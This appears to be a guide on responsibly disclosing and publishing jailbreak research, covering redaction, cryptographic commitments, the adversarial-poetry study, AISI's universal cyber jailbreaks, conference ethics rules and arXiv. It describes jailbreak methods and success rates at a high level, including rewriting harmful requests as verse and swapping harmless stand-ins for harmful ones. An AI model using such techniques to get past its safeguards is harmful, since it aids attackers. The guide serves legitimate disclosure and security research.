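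Redacted examples show how an experiment worked without giving readers everything they would need to repeat it. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of how models handle dangerous biomedical requests, releases cleaned-up descriptions of its 24 scenarios, redacted prompt templates, its scoring rules and its analysis code. Placeholders replace restricted names, quantities and procedures. An outsider can check the scoring method and the statistics, but would have to write new prompts to run the test.

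*Harmless stand-in requests* replace the dangerous subject with an innocent one. A request for a cake recipe can show what a prompt looks like, but it doesn't test the safeguards, because a model has no reason to refuse it. A researcher could instead instruct a model never to discuss baking and measure how often her technique gets a recipe. Others could repeat this test safely, but the instruction may be easier to overcome than refusals learned in training, so she should report the success rate on the dangerous requests alongside the stand-in rate.

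A harmless stand-in, such as a question about baking, removes the dangerous request and answer from a jailbreak example but leaves the technique in place. If the jailbreak is universal, an attacker can swap the baking question for a harmful one. Complete stand-in prompts are therefore best shown to reviewers, or published once every affected provider has a working fix.

*Access on application* lets selected people see what a paper withholds. Owiredu-Ashley, for example, offers the prompts he left out of ADVERSA to researchers who ask him. This is easy to arrange, but it lets authors decide who checks their work, and they could turn away their most determined critics. Maple and colleagues suggest keeping the evidence in a secure store and having third parties verify it. By the time they published, one MLCommons member organisation had reviewed the code for the attacks.

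The student has no such organisation behind her, but she could leave a copy with her university department and have someone there handle applications. The published conditions might include a verifiable identity, a defensive purpose and a promise not to pass the material on. She could also promise an answer within 14 days and publish how many applications the department had accepted and refused.

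### Proving later what the finder held

A finder who withholds her evidence may later need to prove that she had it when she published. Another researcher might claim the discovery, or a critic might accuse her of inventing the logs afterwards. She can prepare for this with a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the contents of a file without revealing them.

She puts the prompts, answers and logs into one archive, *m*, and has her computer generate a long random number, *r*. She then feeds both into a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and prints the result in her paper:

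*h* = SHA-256(*r* followed by *m*).

To prove what she held, she gives *r* and *m* to an auditor, who repeats the calculation and compares the result with the printed string. If she has changed even one character of the archive, the strings won't match, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that produces the same string.

The random number is needed because, if she hashed a short prompt by itself, an attacker could hash millions of likely prompts a second until one matched. If she uses a separate random number for each prompt, she can also commit to the prompts one by one and later reveal one without exposing the rest.

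A commitment proves that the file existed when the student published the string, but not that its contents are true. Someone could commit to invented conversations, so an auditor would still have to compare the logs with the provider's records or repeat some of the tests. A dishonest author could also publish several strings and later reveal only the convenient file, so the paper should say what each string covers. The student needs to keep exact copies of the archive and the random numbers, because the proof fails without them.

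### Two tiers of material in "Unvalidated Trust"

Schwarz (2025), an independent researcher, used several of these remedies together. His paper *Unvalidated Trust* describes 41 patterns by which language models can go from interpreting a text to producing something unsafe. Some of the model outputs looked like working code or attack plans, so he divided his material into two sets.

| | Public set | Restricted set |
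|---|---|---|
| Contents | Test procedure, cleaned-up prompts, scoring rules, summary figures and notes on what he redacted | Full transcripts and the details that the public version conceals |
| Who may see it? | Anyone | Peer reviewers and affected providers |
| Purpose | To explain and check the method | To verify the results, fix the models and test the fixes |
| May recipients share it? | Yes, for analysis and defence | No |

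In the public set, he replaced details such as file paths, system commands and password locations with neutral placeholders. He kept the steps in order so that readers could see how a model had moved from one stage to the next. This suits a paper about mechanisms, but it could reveal too much if the order was the hard part for an attacker to work out. An author who copies this method should ask a specialist whether it was.

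Schwarz also named the four models he tested and gave the dates, 20 August to 10 September 2025. For each result, he reported the number of successes out of 50 or 100 attempts and a margin of error. Two people scored at least a fifth of the attempts in each experiment. These details give readers a good idea of how he got his numbers, even without the transcripts.

His arrangement is less helpful to independent researchers, since only reviewers and affected providers have a regular way to apply for the restricted set. He offers those two groups a cryptographic commitment to the archive. Printing the commitment string in the paper would be more useful, because it would let everyone see the date without revealing anything. He also writes that he contacted the affected providers, but in describing his disclosure process he gives no dates and doesn't say how they replied.

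### The poetry study and its critics

In November 2025, the Italian researchers Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues first described how they got past AI systems by changing the style of their requests, in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. They tested 25 models from nine companies. The 20 harmful requests they wrote as poems succeeded 62 per cent of the time on average. Having a language model turn 1,200 standard test requests into verse raised the success rate from 8 to 43 per cent.

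The first adversarial-poetry paper named every model and gave its success rates, but it withheld the poems and printed a harmless verse about a baker instead. In a follow-up, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), the team also withheld the models' answers. Researchers could apply for more material, and the team would decide each case "solely at our discretion".

The researchers told WIRED that the verse was too dangerous to share and that making it was "probably easier than one might think", according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. Futurism quotes team member Matteo Prandi as saying that almost everybody could do it. The security expert Bruce Schneier disagreed with withholding it, writing in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* on Schneier on Security, "They should release their data."

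The technique is easy, which supports arguments both for and against withholding the poems. Anyone can copy a ready-made poem, and eight of the 20 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But if almost anyone can write one, the paper's title gives away much of the technique, and withholding the poems protects less than it would for a jailbreak that is hard to guess. The team could have kept the poems about weapons and hacking permanently private and released some of the others after the companies had had time to respond.

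Readers could check some claims from what the team did print. The paper's summary reports that verse made jailbreaks up to 18 times as likely to succeed, but the figure in its introduction is three. The results table supports the larger number, because the attack success rate on one model rose from 2.93 to 55.44 per cent.

Readers can't check whether the answers counted as unsafe really were unsafe. Three language models judged the answers, and human reviewers labelled a sample of 600. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges tend to exaggerate harm, but they believe their own success rates are probably too low because they judged cautiously. An outside expert could help settle the question by reading a few hundred answers in private.

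Independent checking would also help address suspicion about the team's motives. A commenter on Schneier's post relayed the charge that the paper was marketing, since most of its authors had ties to Dexai, a company that sells ethical-AI services. A commercial interest is a good reason not to rely on the team's word alone, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

The researchers seem to have given fair warning. According to eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks*, they contacted all the companies before publishing, and only Anthropic replied, saying it was reviewing the findings. The dates of those messages would have helped readers judge how long the companies had to respond.

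In May 2026, a New York Times article carried by The Spokesman-Review printed a line of the kind of verse that had fooled the models. One line is much less than a working prompt, but an author who withholds her prompts should also decide what to show journalists and agree with them beforehand on what they may print.

### What the AI Security Institute reveals

AISI usually reveals less about its jailbreaks than the poetry team did. In December 2025, it wrote that its tests with OpenAI and Anthropic had uncovered dozens of weaknesses, including "new universal jailbreak paths", but it did not describe them. Its 2026 report on GPT-5.5 gave more detail. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* says the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks that the model carried out on its own.

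AISI's experts took six hours to develop this jailbreak. That figure is useful to publish because it shows how much effort the attack took without explaining how to carry it out. OpenAI later updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. By disclosing this, AISI kept readers from assuming that the updates had worked.

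OpenAI itself published an account of AISI's findings on GPT-5.6. Penligent, a security vendor, reports that, according to OpenAI's document, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. A forecast like this shows readers that the company had stopped particular attacks, not the whole class.

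AISI can say so little partly because people already trust it and the provider can confirm that it received the jailbreak. A student who announced a universal jailbreak with no details would struggle to convince anyone, so she needs to offer more evidence, such as a commitment or an outside expert's confirmation. Even with AISI, readers depend on two organisations that work together voluntarily, and they cannot independently check either one's account.

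AISI sometimes publishes techniques. In February 2026, it announced on its blog a new automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It may therefore treat a method of general scientific interest differently from a specific flaw in a product that a company is about to release.

### Publishing a blog post instead of a paper

A finder who doesn't have enough for a paper, or doesn't want to wait for one, can write a blog post and explain the decision to publish at whatever length it needs. In *From safety research prompt to cross-model universal*, a researcher describes finding a universal jailbreak during other safety work, withholds the jailbreak itself, and devotes a section to the decision to publish.

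The author can also correct a post within minutes. Schneier published his comments on the poetry study on 28 November 2025 and added a dated link to a rebuttal on 7 December. Dated additions are better than silent changes because other people may already have quoted the original. For the same reason, an author who removes a dangerous sentence should note the removal without repeating the sentence.

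Publishing a joint post with the provider is easier than making the provider a co-author of a paper. The provider can confirm from its own records when it received the report and what it changed, but it may also press for gentler wording. The finder can avoid this by writing her own account and letting the provider add a signed reply. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses outside reviews of AI companies, suggests that such a reply could list the recommendations the company will follow, who is responsible for each, and when it expects to finish. It also suggests that evaluators state whether anything they left out is material to their conclusions. A finder could do the same in a post or a paper.

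More people will read a post, and many of them won't know what a universal jailbreak or a success rate is. Journalists may repeat only the headline. The student should therefore state the limits of her finding in the first paragraph, for example that the first company has blocked nearly all attempts and that an expert would learn little from the answers.

A post's main weakness is that nobody outside has to review it before it appears. A new preprint may also be unreviewed, but its author usually expects to face reviewers later. Readers' comments can help. One reader of *From safety research prompt to cross-model universal* asked for the cases in which the jailbreak had lowered the success rate to be highlighted. But comments come after publication, too late to stop a dangerous detail from spreading. Before posting, the student should ask one colleague to check the numbers and another to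 look for anything that would help an attacker.

### Writing the disclosure statement

Some disclosure promises are too vague for readers to check whether they were kept. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) commits to sharing its findings with "relevant stakeholders" but doesn't name them or give a date.

The statement in *Whisper Leak* (2025), which concerns a privacy attack rather than a jailbreak, is much better. The paper reports that the researchers began notifying 28 providers in June 2025 and that four introduced defences: OpenAI and xAI in August, Mistral AI in September and Microsoft in October. It adds that some providers declined to act, that others never replied, and that the researchers collected all their results before the fixes. It doesn't name the providers that declined or never replied, so customers of the other 24 can't tell whether their provider did anything.

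The student's statement could be about 120 words long. Suppose the first company's model is called Larch 4.1 and the rival's is Rowan 2. By 19 June, 60 days after she wrote to the rival, the first company has consented to publication. She could write:

"I found this jailbreak in Larch 4.1 on 20 February 2026 and reported it to Larch's provider on 2 March. The provider retrained a classifier on 14 April. On 28 April, 4 of 300 attempts on Larch 4.1 succeeded, compared with 180 of 300 before the change. The jailbreak also works on Rowan 2. I reported it to Rowan's provider on 20 April, but the provider has not answered my three messages. On 15 June, 33 of 50 attempts on Rowan 2 succeeded. I am publishing with the written consent of Larch's provider. I withhold all prompts and answers, so readers cannot repeat the tests from this paper alone. Researchers and affected providers may apply for the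 prompts. The appendix contains my scoring rules and a hash of the full archive."

If she names Rowan 2, she shows attackers which model is still vulnerable, but she also warns Rowan's customers and may finally get its provider to respond. Naming it seems right if her colleague couldn't rebuild the jailbreak from the draft. If he could, she might write only that the technique works on "one other current model", and tell Rowan's provider privately that she has left out the model's name.

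### If the jailbreak works again

A jailbreak may start working again when a provider releases a new model or loosens a classifier. The student should first run a full retest, so that one lucky success doesn't cause a false alarm. If the technique does work again, she should report it the same day and mention that a description is already public. She should also reassess its severity, because a newer model may give an attacker much more help than the old one.

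If the jailbreak starts working again, the researcher shouldn't announce it immediately. Attackers who had ignored her paper because the provider had fixed the problem would learn that it was worth another look. If she printed the prompts, she should take them down from any page she controls, although copies will remain elsewhere, and give the provider about a week before announcing it. If she published only a general description and nobody seems to be using the technique, 30 days would be reasonable. She should also tell everyone who received the prompts on request that they work again, and stop granting access until the provider has responded.

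After that she can add a dated note to the post, or to a new version of the paper:

"Update, 12 October 2026: On 28 September this technique succeeded in 41 of 100 attempts on Larch 5. I told the provider that day. It changed a classifier on 8 October, and on 11 October none of 300 attempts succeeded."

If the provider hasn't fixed the problem by the end of the new period, she can still publish a note giving the date of her report and the provider's response. She should keep the prompts private, even if she had planned to release them after the original fix.

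## How conferences, journals and arXiv handle attack papers

The student can publish a blog post without asking anyone except the company she signed with. A conference paper also has to get past reviewers, who may reject it because she never told a provider about the jailbreak or because she won't share her prompts. Each conference sets out its rules in a yearly call for papers. The four leading security conferences are USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), ACM CCS and NDSS, and their rules differ on much of what matters to someone with a jailbreak. The main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, ask about ethics in more general terms, as do the language-technology conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). arXiv, the server where researchers in all these fields post preprints, has almost no requirements.

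### What each conference requires

| Conference | Must authors tell the provider, and by when? | Is an ethics section compulsory? | Who reviews the ethics? | What can lead to rejection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | No rule in the call | No, but strongly encouraged | The ordinary reviewers and the chairs | Ethical grounds, or no appendix on code and data |
| IEEE S&P 2027 | Yes, by the rebuttal deadline | Yes, as a field on the form and later in the paper | An ethics committee, for papers that reviewers flag | Undisclosed flaws, or serious ethical or legal concerns |
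| ACM CCS 2026 | Expected as a way to reduce harm, with no date | Yes, if the work raises concerns | The chairs of each subject track | A missing ethics section, or code withheld without good reason |
| NDSS 2027 | They should report it or give a plan, for high-impact flaws | No | An ethics board, for papers that reviewers flag | Too little evidence that authors dealt with ethical or legal concerns |
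| NeurIPS 2025 | No specific date | A compulsory checklist instead | Ethics reviewers, for flagged papers | A missing checklist, or serious ethical concerns |
| ICML 2025 | No specific date | Yes, as an impact statement | Ethics reviewers, for flagged papers | Serious ethical concerns |
| ICLR 2025 | No specific date | No, but encouraged | Ethics reviewers, for flagged papers | Breach of its code of ethics |
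| ACL venues 2025 | No specific date | A compulsory checklist instead | Ethics reviewers, for flagged papers | A missing section on limitations, or serious ethical concerns |

The machine-learning and ACL conferences revise their forms every year, so an author should check the current ones before relying on the 2025 rows.

Only the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy sets a deadline for telling affected vendors. It strongly recommends that authors do so before they submit, and requires it by the rebuttal deadline, the last day for answering reviewers' questions. Authors who can't meet that deadline must email the chairs, who allow more time only in exceptional situations. If authors haven't told the vendors when they submit, the paper must explain why and describe their plan for doing so. The conference has no conditional acceptance, so reviewers can't accept a paper on the promise of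 later disclosure, and they may treat the lack of disclosure as a reason to reject it. The rule covers software, hardware and "any other kind of vulnerability in deployed systems", which seems broad enough to include a jailbreak of a public chatbot.

The other three are vaguer. NDSS asks authors who report a potentially high-impact vulnerability to describe their disclosure, or at least their plan for it. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* gives responsible disclosure as an example of the steps an ethics section should discuss. USENIX has no disclosure rule in its 2027 call, although it asks reviewers to judge the ethics of every submission. None of the four sets a number of days for the provider to respond, so authors have to arrange a fair embargo themselves. An author could technically comply with every call by writing to the provider the day before she submits.

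USENIX made ethics sections compulsory for 2025, which surprised many authors. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues report that more than 20 per cent of papers did not comply in the first cycle, mainly because they had no such section. For 2026, according to IEEE's *USENIX Security 2026*, authors also had to attest that they had considered the ethics of the research and of their plans after publication, and the chairs could reject a paper unread if the statements were missing. The section is voluntary again for 2027.

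USENIX doesn't explain the reversal in its call. Some of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees had warned that too many rules would encourage mere compliance, with authors having a language model write the section. USENIX now expects most papers to need little ethical analysis, but wants serious effort where there is "new and/or substantive risk of harm". A working jailbreak of a current model probably poses such a risk, so its finder should write the section anyway.

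A conference can also reject a jailbreak paper before anyone considers its ethics. ACM CCS treats collections of examples and trial-and-error probes as out of scope, and wants attacks that work on more than one model. NDSS may reject papers that contribute mainly to AI. Authors who test more companies' models to meet the CCS rule also have more companies to warn.

Journals take submissions all year, so an author can submit when the embargo ends instead of fitting the embargo around a deadline. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* reviews papers in public and expects a broader impact statement if the work carries a significant risk.

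### The Linux kernel study and the committees that followed

Ethics committees at security conferences are only a few years old, and people in the field often trace them to a paper from the University of Minnesota. The researchers wanted to know whether someone could slip security flaws into open-source software by submitting code changes that looked helpful. They tried it on the Linux kernel without asking the developers who review such changes. IEEE S&P accepted the paper for its 2021 conference. The kernel's developers then objected strongly, and in April 2021 a leading maintainer banned the university from contributing. The researchers withdrew the paper.

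According to Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, the researchers were advised during peer review to consult their institution's ethics board. The board decided that the study did not involve human subjects, though the researchers had in effect experimented on the developers. Such boards mostly deal with medicine and social science, and their members may not know enough about software to see who could be harmed.

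IEEE S&P and USENIX Security both set up research ethics committees in 2022. USENIX's first committee had 15 experienced reviewers. Nine of the 20 people Hantke and colleagues interviewed mentioned the kernel study as a reason for the greater attention to ethics, but one senior researcher called it only "a catalyst" for a change that was already under way. NDSS has since added an ethics board, while ACM CCS leaves ethics questions to the chairs of its subject tracks.

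In the usual process, as committee chairs described it to Hantke and colleagues, a reviewer flags a paper, and one or two committee members read it and question the authors through the submission website. The committee then makes a recommendation, and the conference chairs decide. Chairs have sometimes published a disputed paper with a statement about its ethics instead of rejecting it, as they did with Encore, a study of internet censorship that critics feared could endanger people in repressive countries. IEEE S&P now publishes a short review with every accepted paper, listing the committee's remaining concerns, and lets the authors reply.

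A researcher who tests a hosted chatbot from her own account is in a better position than the Minnesota group, because she isn't deceiving volunteers. If she joined a bounty, she also has the company's consent, whereas the Minnesota group never had consent from the kernel's developers. But the provider's staff may still spend hours investigating her prompts, and IEEE S&P asks authors who experiment on other people's live systems to discuss such harms, including wasted employee time. A university board's approval may not be enough, since ACM CCS warns authors that it is neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient.

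### Reviewers read the attack first

A conference's reviewers may have a paper for months before the public sees it. They promise confidentiality, but some of them work for companies that the paper may concern. The IEEE S&P 2027 committee, for example, includes people at Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research. USENIX excludes reviewers who have close ties to an author, such as a shared employer or recent joint work, but its list of conflicts doesn't include working for the company whose product the paper attacks.

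Such a reviewer may face a dilemma that *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) takes from earlier work on security ethics. An industry researcher reviewing an anonymous paper finds that it reveals a severe flaw in her employer's software. Warning her employer would betray the authors' confidence, but keeping quiet would leave users exposed. Lent and colleagues point out that the paper's authors could have spared her this choice by planning coordinated disclosure from the start.

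Confidential submissions can also leak. In January 2026, ACM CCS announced that outsiders had exploited a flaw in HotCRP, the website that many security conferences use to manage submissions, and downloaded about 500 papers and attachments before the submission deadline. The intruders couldn't see who had written or would review the papers, but they got any working prompts in the files. The incident is a good reason to tell the provider earlier than IEEE S&P requires, which is by the rebuttal deadline.

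A reviewer can accidentally leak a paper by pasting it into a chatbot for help with the review. ACM CCS forbids reviewers from giving any part of a submission to a public AI service.

ICLR posts anonymous submissions publicly soon after its deadline, so an author submitting a jailbreak there should make sure any embargo ends before that deadline. NeurIPS and ICML normally make papers public only after acceptance, which gives a provider a few more months.

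An author may also agree to an extension when the paper is already under review. USENIX handles this best, because authors can ask it to hold back a paper from its first 2027 cycle until the symposium opens on 11 August. Otherwise, it publishes those papers after the final versions arrive in January. IEEE S&P requires the final version within a month of acceptance and publishes it immediately. Neither IEEE S&P nor NDSS lets authors withdraw a paper once they have received the reviews, so authors submitting to either should settle the publication date with the provider before then.

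### Anonymous papers and public thanks

All four security conferences hide authors' names from reviewers. But a provider may want to thank the finder by name on its website, and the finder may want the credit. If the acknowledgment describes the jailbreak, a reviewer who searches for it will learn who wrote the paper.

Security conferences have rules that partly reconcile anonymous review with public disclosure. IEEE S&P tells authors not to print full CVE numbers in a submission, because reviewers could look them up and identify the discoverer. A CERT/CC notice that names the finder would also reveal their identity. USENIX allows authors to give talks, post preprints and disclose flaws to vendors or the public during review, as long as they don't appear to time publicity to reveal who they are. IEEE S&P also permits preprints and talks but asks authors not to advertise their results widely.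 NDSS accepts preprints but doesn't encourage them, and it bans wide advertising.

None of these three calls covers credit from a provider. The finder can ask the company to delay its public acknowledgment until the conference has decided on the paper, which should be no burden to the company. If the acknowledgment is already published, she can leave it online, since reporting a flaw breaks no rule, but she shouldn't link to it from the paper or draw attention to it on social media.

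A researcher who submits a jailbreak paper for anonymous review still has to show reviewers that she told the provider. She can give the dates of her reports and the provider's response, and leave out her name, reference numbers and quotations from public posts. If reviewers doubt her, she can offer to show the correspondence to the chairs, who can check it without revealing her identity to the reviewers.

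### When reviewers want the prompts

Conferences increasingly want authors to share a paper's artefacts, meaning the code, data and other material behind it. For a jailbreak paper, these include the prompts, the program that generates them, and the model's answers. An author who withholds them to protect the public may seem to be hiding weak results.

Under USENIX's earlier *Ethics and open science policy*, authors who didn't share their artefacts publicly and permanently faced immediate rejection, even if the conference had conditionally accepted their paper. The 2027 call is more flexible. It requires an appendix on open science with every submission, but lets authors withhold artefacts from the public because of licences, harm to the people studied or "adversarial risk". USENIX asks authors to mark what they won't publish and, if they can, to show it to reviewers. If a contract such as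 an NDA prevents this, they must explain so in the appendix.

ACM CCS has a similar appendix and lists more reasons for withholding material, including responsible disclosure and the danger of releasing an attack too early. It encourages authors to supply partial, synthetic or redacted material instead, so harmless stand-in requests could be useful. Reviewers may still reject a paper if they can't evaluate a central claim and don't find the reason for withholding material convincing. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy strongly encourages sharing but doesn't require it, and NDSS's Artifact Evaluation is optional for authors.

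So a jailbreak author can withhold her prompts from the public at all four, and is safest if she shows them to reviewers. ACM CCS requires the paper itself to include a web address for online artefacts, and anyone who obtains the paper could open an unprotected link. In a leak like the one in January, the intruders would have got the prompts along with the text. An author could encrypt the archive and ask the chairs whether she may give the password separately, through the submission form. She would also need to remove the link before posting the paper as a preprint.

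USENIX and ACM CCS give authors three days after the deadline to finish uploading artefacts, then freeze the artefacts. An author who later finds a dangerous example in the archive can't quietly replace it, so she should have a colleague check the archive before the deadline and write to the chairs if the check misses anything.

### How often authors report telling a provider

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many jailbreak papers report a warning to the provider, but three studies of related fields give some idea.

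Sri Ramulu and colleagues hand-coded all 1,154 papers from the four security conferences in 2024 for whether they discussed ethics and whether they mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. They found that 257 papers (22 per cent) mentioned disclosure and 839 didn't discuss ethics at all. Most of the 839 were about theory, system design or ways of finding flaws, and reported no specific vulnerability, so the omission doesn't mean that most authors neglected a duty. The study can't show what share of authors with something to disclose did so.

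In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito review research on AI agents that hack autonomously, a topic closer to jailbreaks. In June 2026 they searched a scholarly database and followed citations from two early papers, finding 54 papers from 2023 to 2026, some of them preprints. Happe coded the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then coded the papers again, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

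Nine of the 54 papers reported deliberately getting around a model's safeguards, and none of the nine mentioned telling the provider. Some of those researchers may have told a provider without saying so in the paper. They were studying hacking agents and may have seen the jailbreak as a tool for building one rather than as a finding. A provider would want to know about it either way. Researchers on three other papers had contacted a provider about dangerous abilities they had seen, so the practice was not unknown in the field.

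Happe and Cito also found that 57 per cent of the papers acknowledged that their work could help attackers, but only 15 per cent described a concrete countermeasure. Twenty-one papers released their code, and another six printed offensive prompts without the full code. Only four withheld code or restricted access for security reasons. Most of the papers predate the 2026 conference rules, so a later count could be better.

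Lent and colleagues searched 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, published at ACL venues from 2019 to 2024, for signs that the authors had contacted a vendor. They checked the ethics and limitations sections, introduction, conclusion and footnotes, then searched for words such as "disclose" and "company". They concluded that responsible disclosure was not widely adopted. The search terms they used to find papers covered older kinds of attack, such as hidden backdoors in a model, and would have missed many jailbreak papers. They also excluded unreviewed preprints, including the 2023 attack by Zou and colleagues, who did warn the companies. But the ACL venues already had ethics checks for part of that period, so general questions about ethics evidently don't lead most authors to write to a vendor.

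A conference could improve these figures with little effort by adding two questions to its form, asking which deployed systems the attack works on and when the authors told each company. IEEE S&P already asks for most of this in prose. With fixed questions, someone could count the answers every year.

### arXiv

arXiv publishes preprints within days, without peer review. Volunteer moderators check that a paper is a scholarly work of plausible interest to researchers and is filed in the right subject category. They don't repeat experiments or ask whether anyone warned the provider. arXiv has rules on matters such as plagiarism, copyright and professional tone, but no prominent rule on text that could help an attacker. A moderator might still hold back a paper with obviously dangerous instructions, but an author can't rely on that, because moderators handle many papers and may not recognise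 a working jailbreak.

A researcher can cancel a submission until arXiv announces it, usually within a day or two. After that, she can replace or withdraw the paper, but the earlier versions stay public. A replacement becomes version 2, and version 1 remains available from the same page. A withdrawal adds a notice that readers should not rely on the paper. arXiv keeps old versions so that anyone following a citation can find the text that was cited. It removes a paper completely only in rare cases, usually for legal reasons, and by then search engines and other sites will have made their own copies.

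An author can add material to an arXiv paper later but can't remove what she has already posted. Version 1 should contain only what she would be willing to have public if the jailbreak started working again the next day. If she is unsure about a prompt, a success rate for a competing provider's model or the name of a company that hasn't replied, she should leave it out and decide again when she has the retest results. She also needs to have every consent before she posts, because a company that objects a week later can't get the text removed by asking her to withdraw the paper.

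Hidden text in a submission can also reveal a prompt that the author meant to withhold. Authors who write in LaTeX, a typesetting system common in science, have to upload their source files to arXiv, which lets anyone download them. Researchers often leave notes and deleted passages in these files, marked so that they don't appear in the paper, and a prompt removed this way is still readable in the source. A black bar drawn over text in a figure may also leave the text underneath for readers to copy. An author should delete such passages from the source files, redact images before inserting them, and then download the submission from the preview page to check it.

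arXiv's permanence also has an advantage. If the author prints her cryptographic commitment in version 1, its public date protects her claim to the discovery while a conference takes months to decide.

### A calendar for the student's paper

The student's jailbreak works on Larch 4.1 and Rowan 2. Suppose Larch's provider agrees on 5 June that she can publish it and show reviewers the prompts, and she wants to present the work at USENIX Security 2027. The conference dates below are real.

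| Date | Disclosure | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2026 | She reports to Larch's provider | |
| 20 April | She reports to Rowan's provider | |
| 6 May | She has no consent to show reviewers anything | She lets NDSS's summer deadline pass |
| 5 June | Larch's provider consents | |
| 19 June | Rowan's 60 days end without a reply | She posts version 1 on arXiv, without prompts |
| 18 August | | She registers the title, author and abstract with USENIX |
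| 25 August | | She submits the anonymous paper |
| 28 August | | She finishes uploading the prompts for reviewers |
| 28 September | The jailbreak works on Larch 5, and she tells the provider and the USENIX chairs | |
| 6 October | | USENIX announces early rejections, and her paper survives |
| 12 October | Larch's provider has fixed it again, and her retest finds no successes | She posts version 2 on arXiv with a dated note |
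| 5–12 November | | She answers the reviewers and reports the new retest |
| 3 December | | USENIX accepts the paper |
| 14 January 2027 | | She sends the final version, which USENIX then publishes |
| 11 August 2027 | | The symposium opens |

When reviewers first see the attack, Larch's provider has known about it for 176 days and Rowan's for 127. These intervals would also satisfy IEEE S&P's stricter rule. The arXiv version appears about seven months before the conference version, so other researchers can learn about the weakness without waiting for USENIX.

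Her preprint carries her name, and a reviewer may come across it. USENIX allows this, but she should avoid promoting the preprint around 25 August. She also has to change the disclosure statement for the anonymous version. If she prints the same commitment string in both, a reviewer who searches for it will find the preprint. She can avoid this by making a second commitment to the same archive with a new random number.

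The researcher tells the chairs in September because the reviewers now hold prompts that work again. The chairs can warn the reviewers without revealing who she is. She can't change the paper at that stage, so she reports what happened in her November rebuttal and in the final version.

If USENIX had rejected the paper in December, she couldn't have sent it to the second 2027 cycle. She would have had to find another conference, whose reviewers would also have seen the prompts. Meanwhile, the preprint would have remained the public record.

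USENIX's second submission cycle closes on 26 January 2027. Someone who finds a jailbreak this autumn and wants to give the provider 60 days before reviewers see it needs to send the report by 27 November. USENIX will publish the papers accepted in that cycle on 11 August, so the provider has another six months if the fix is difficult.
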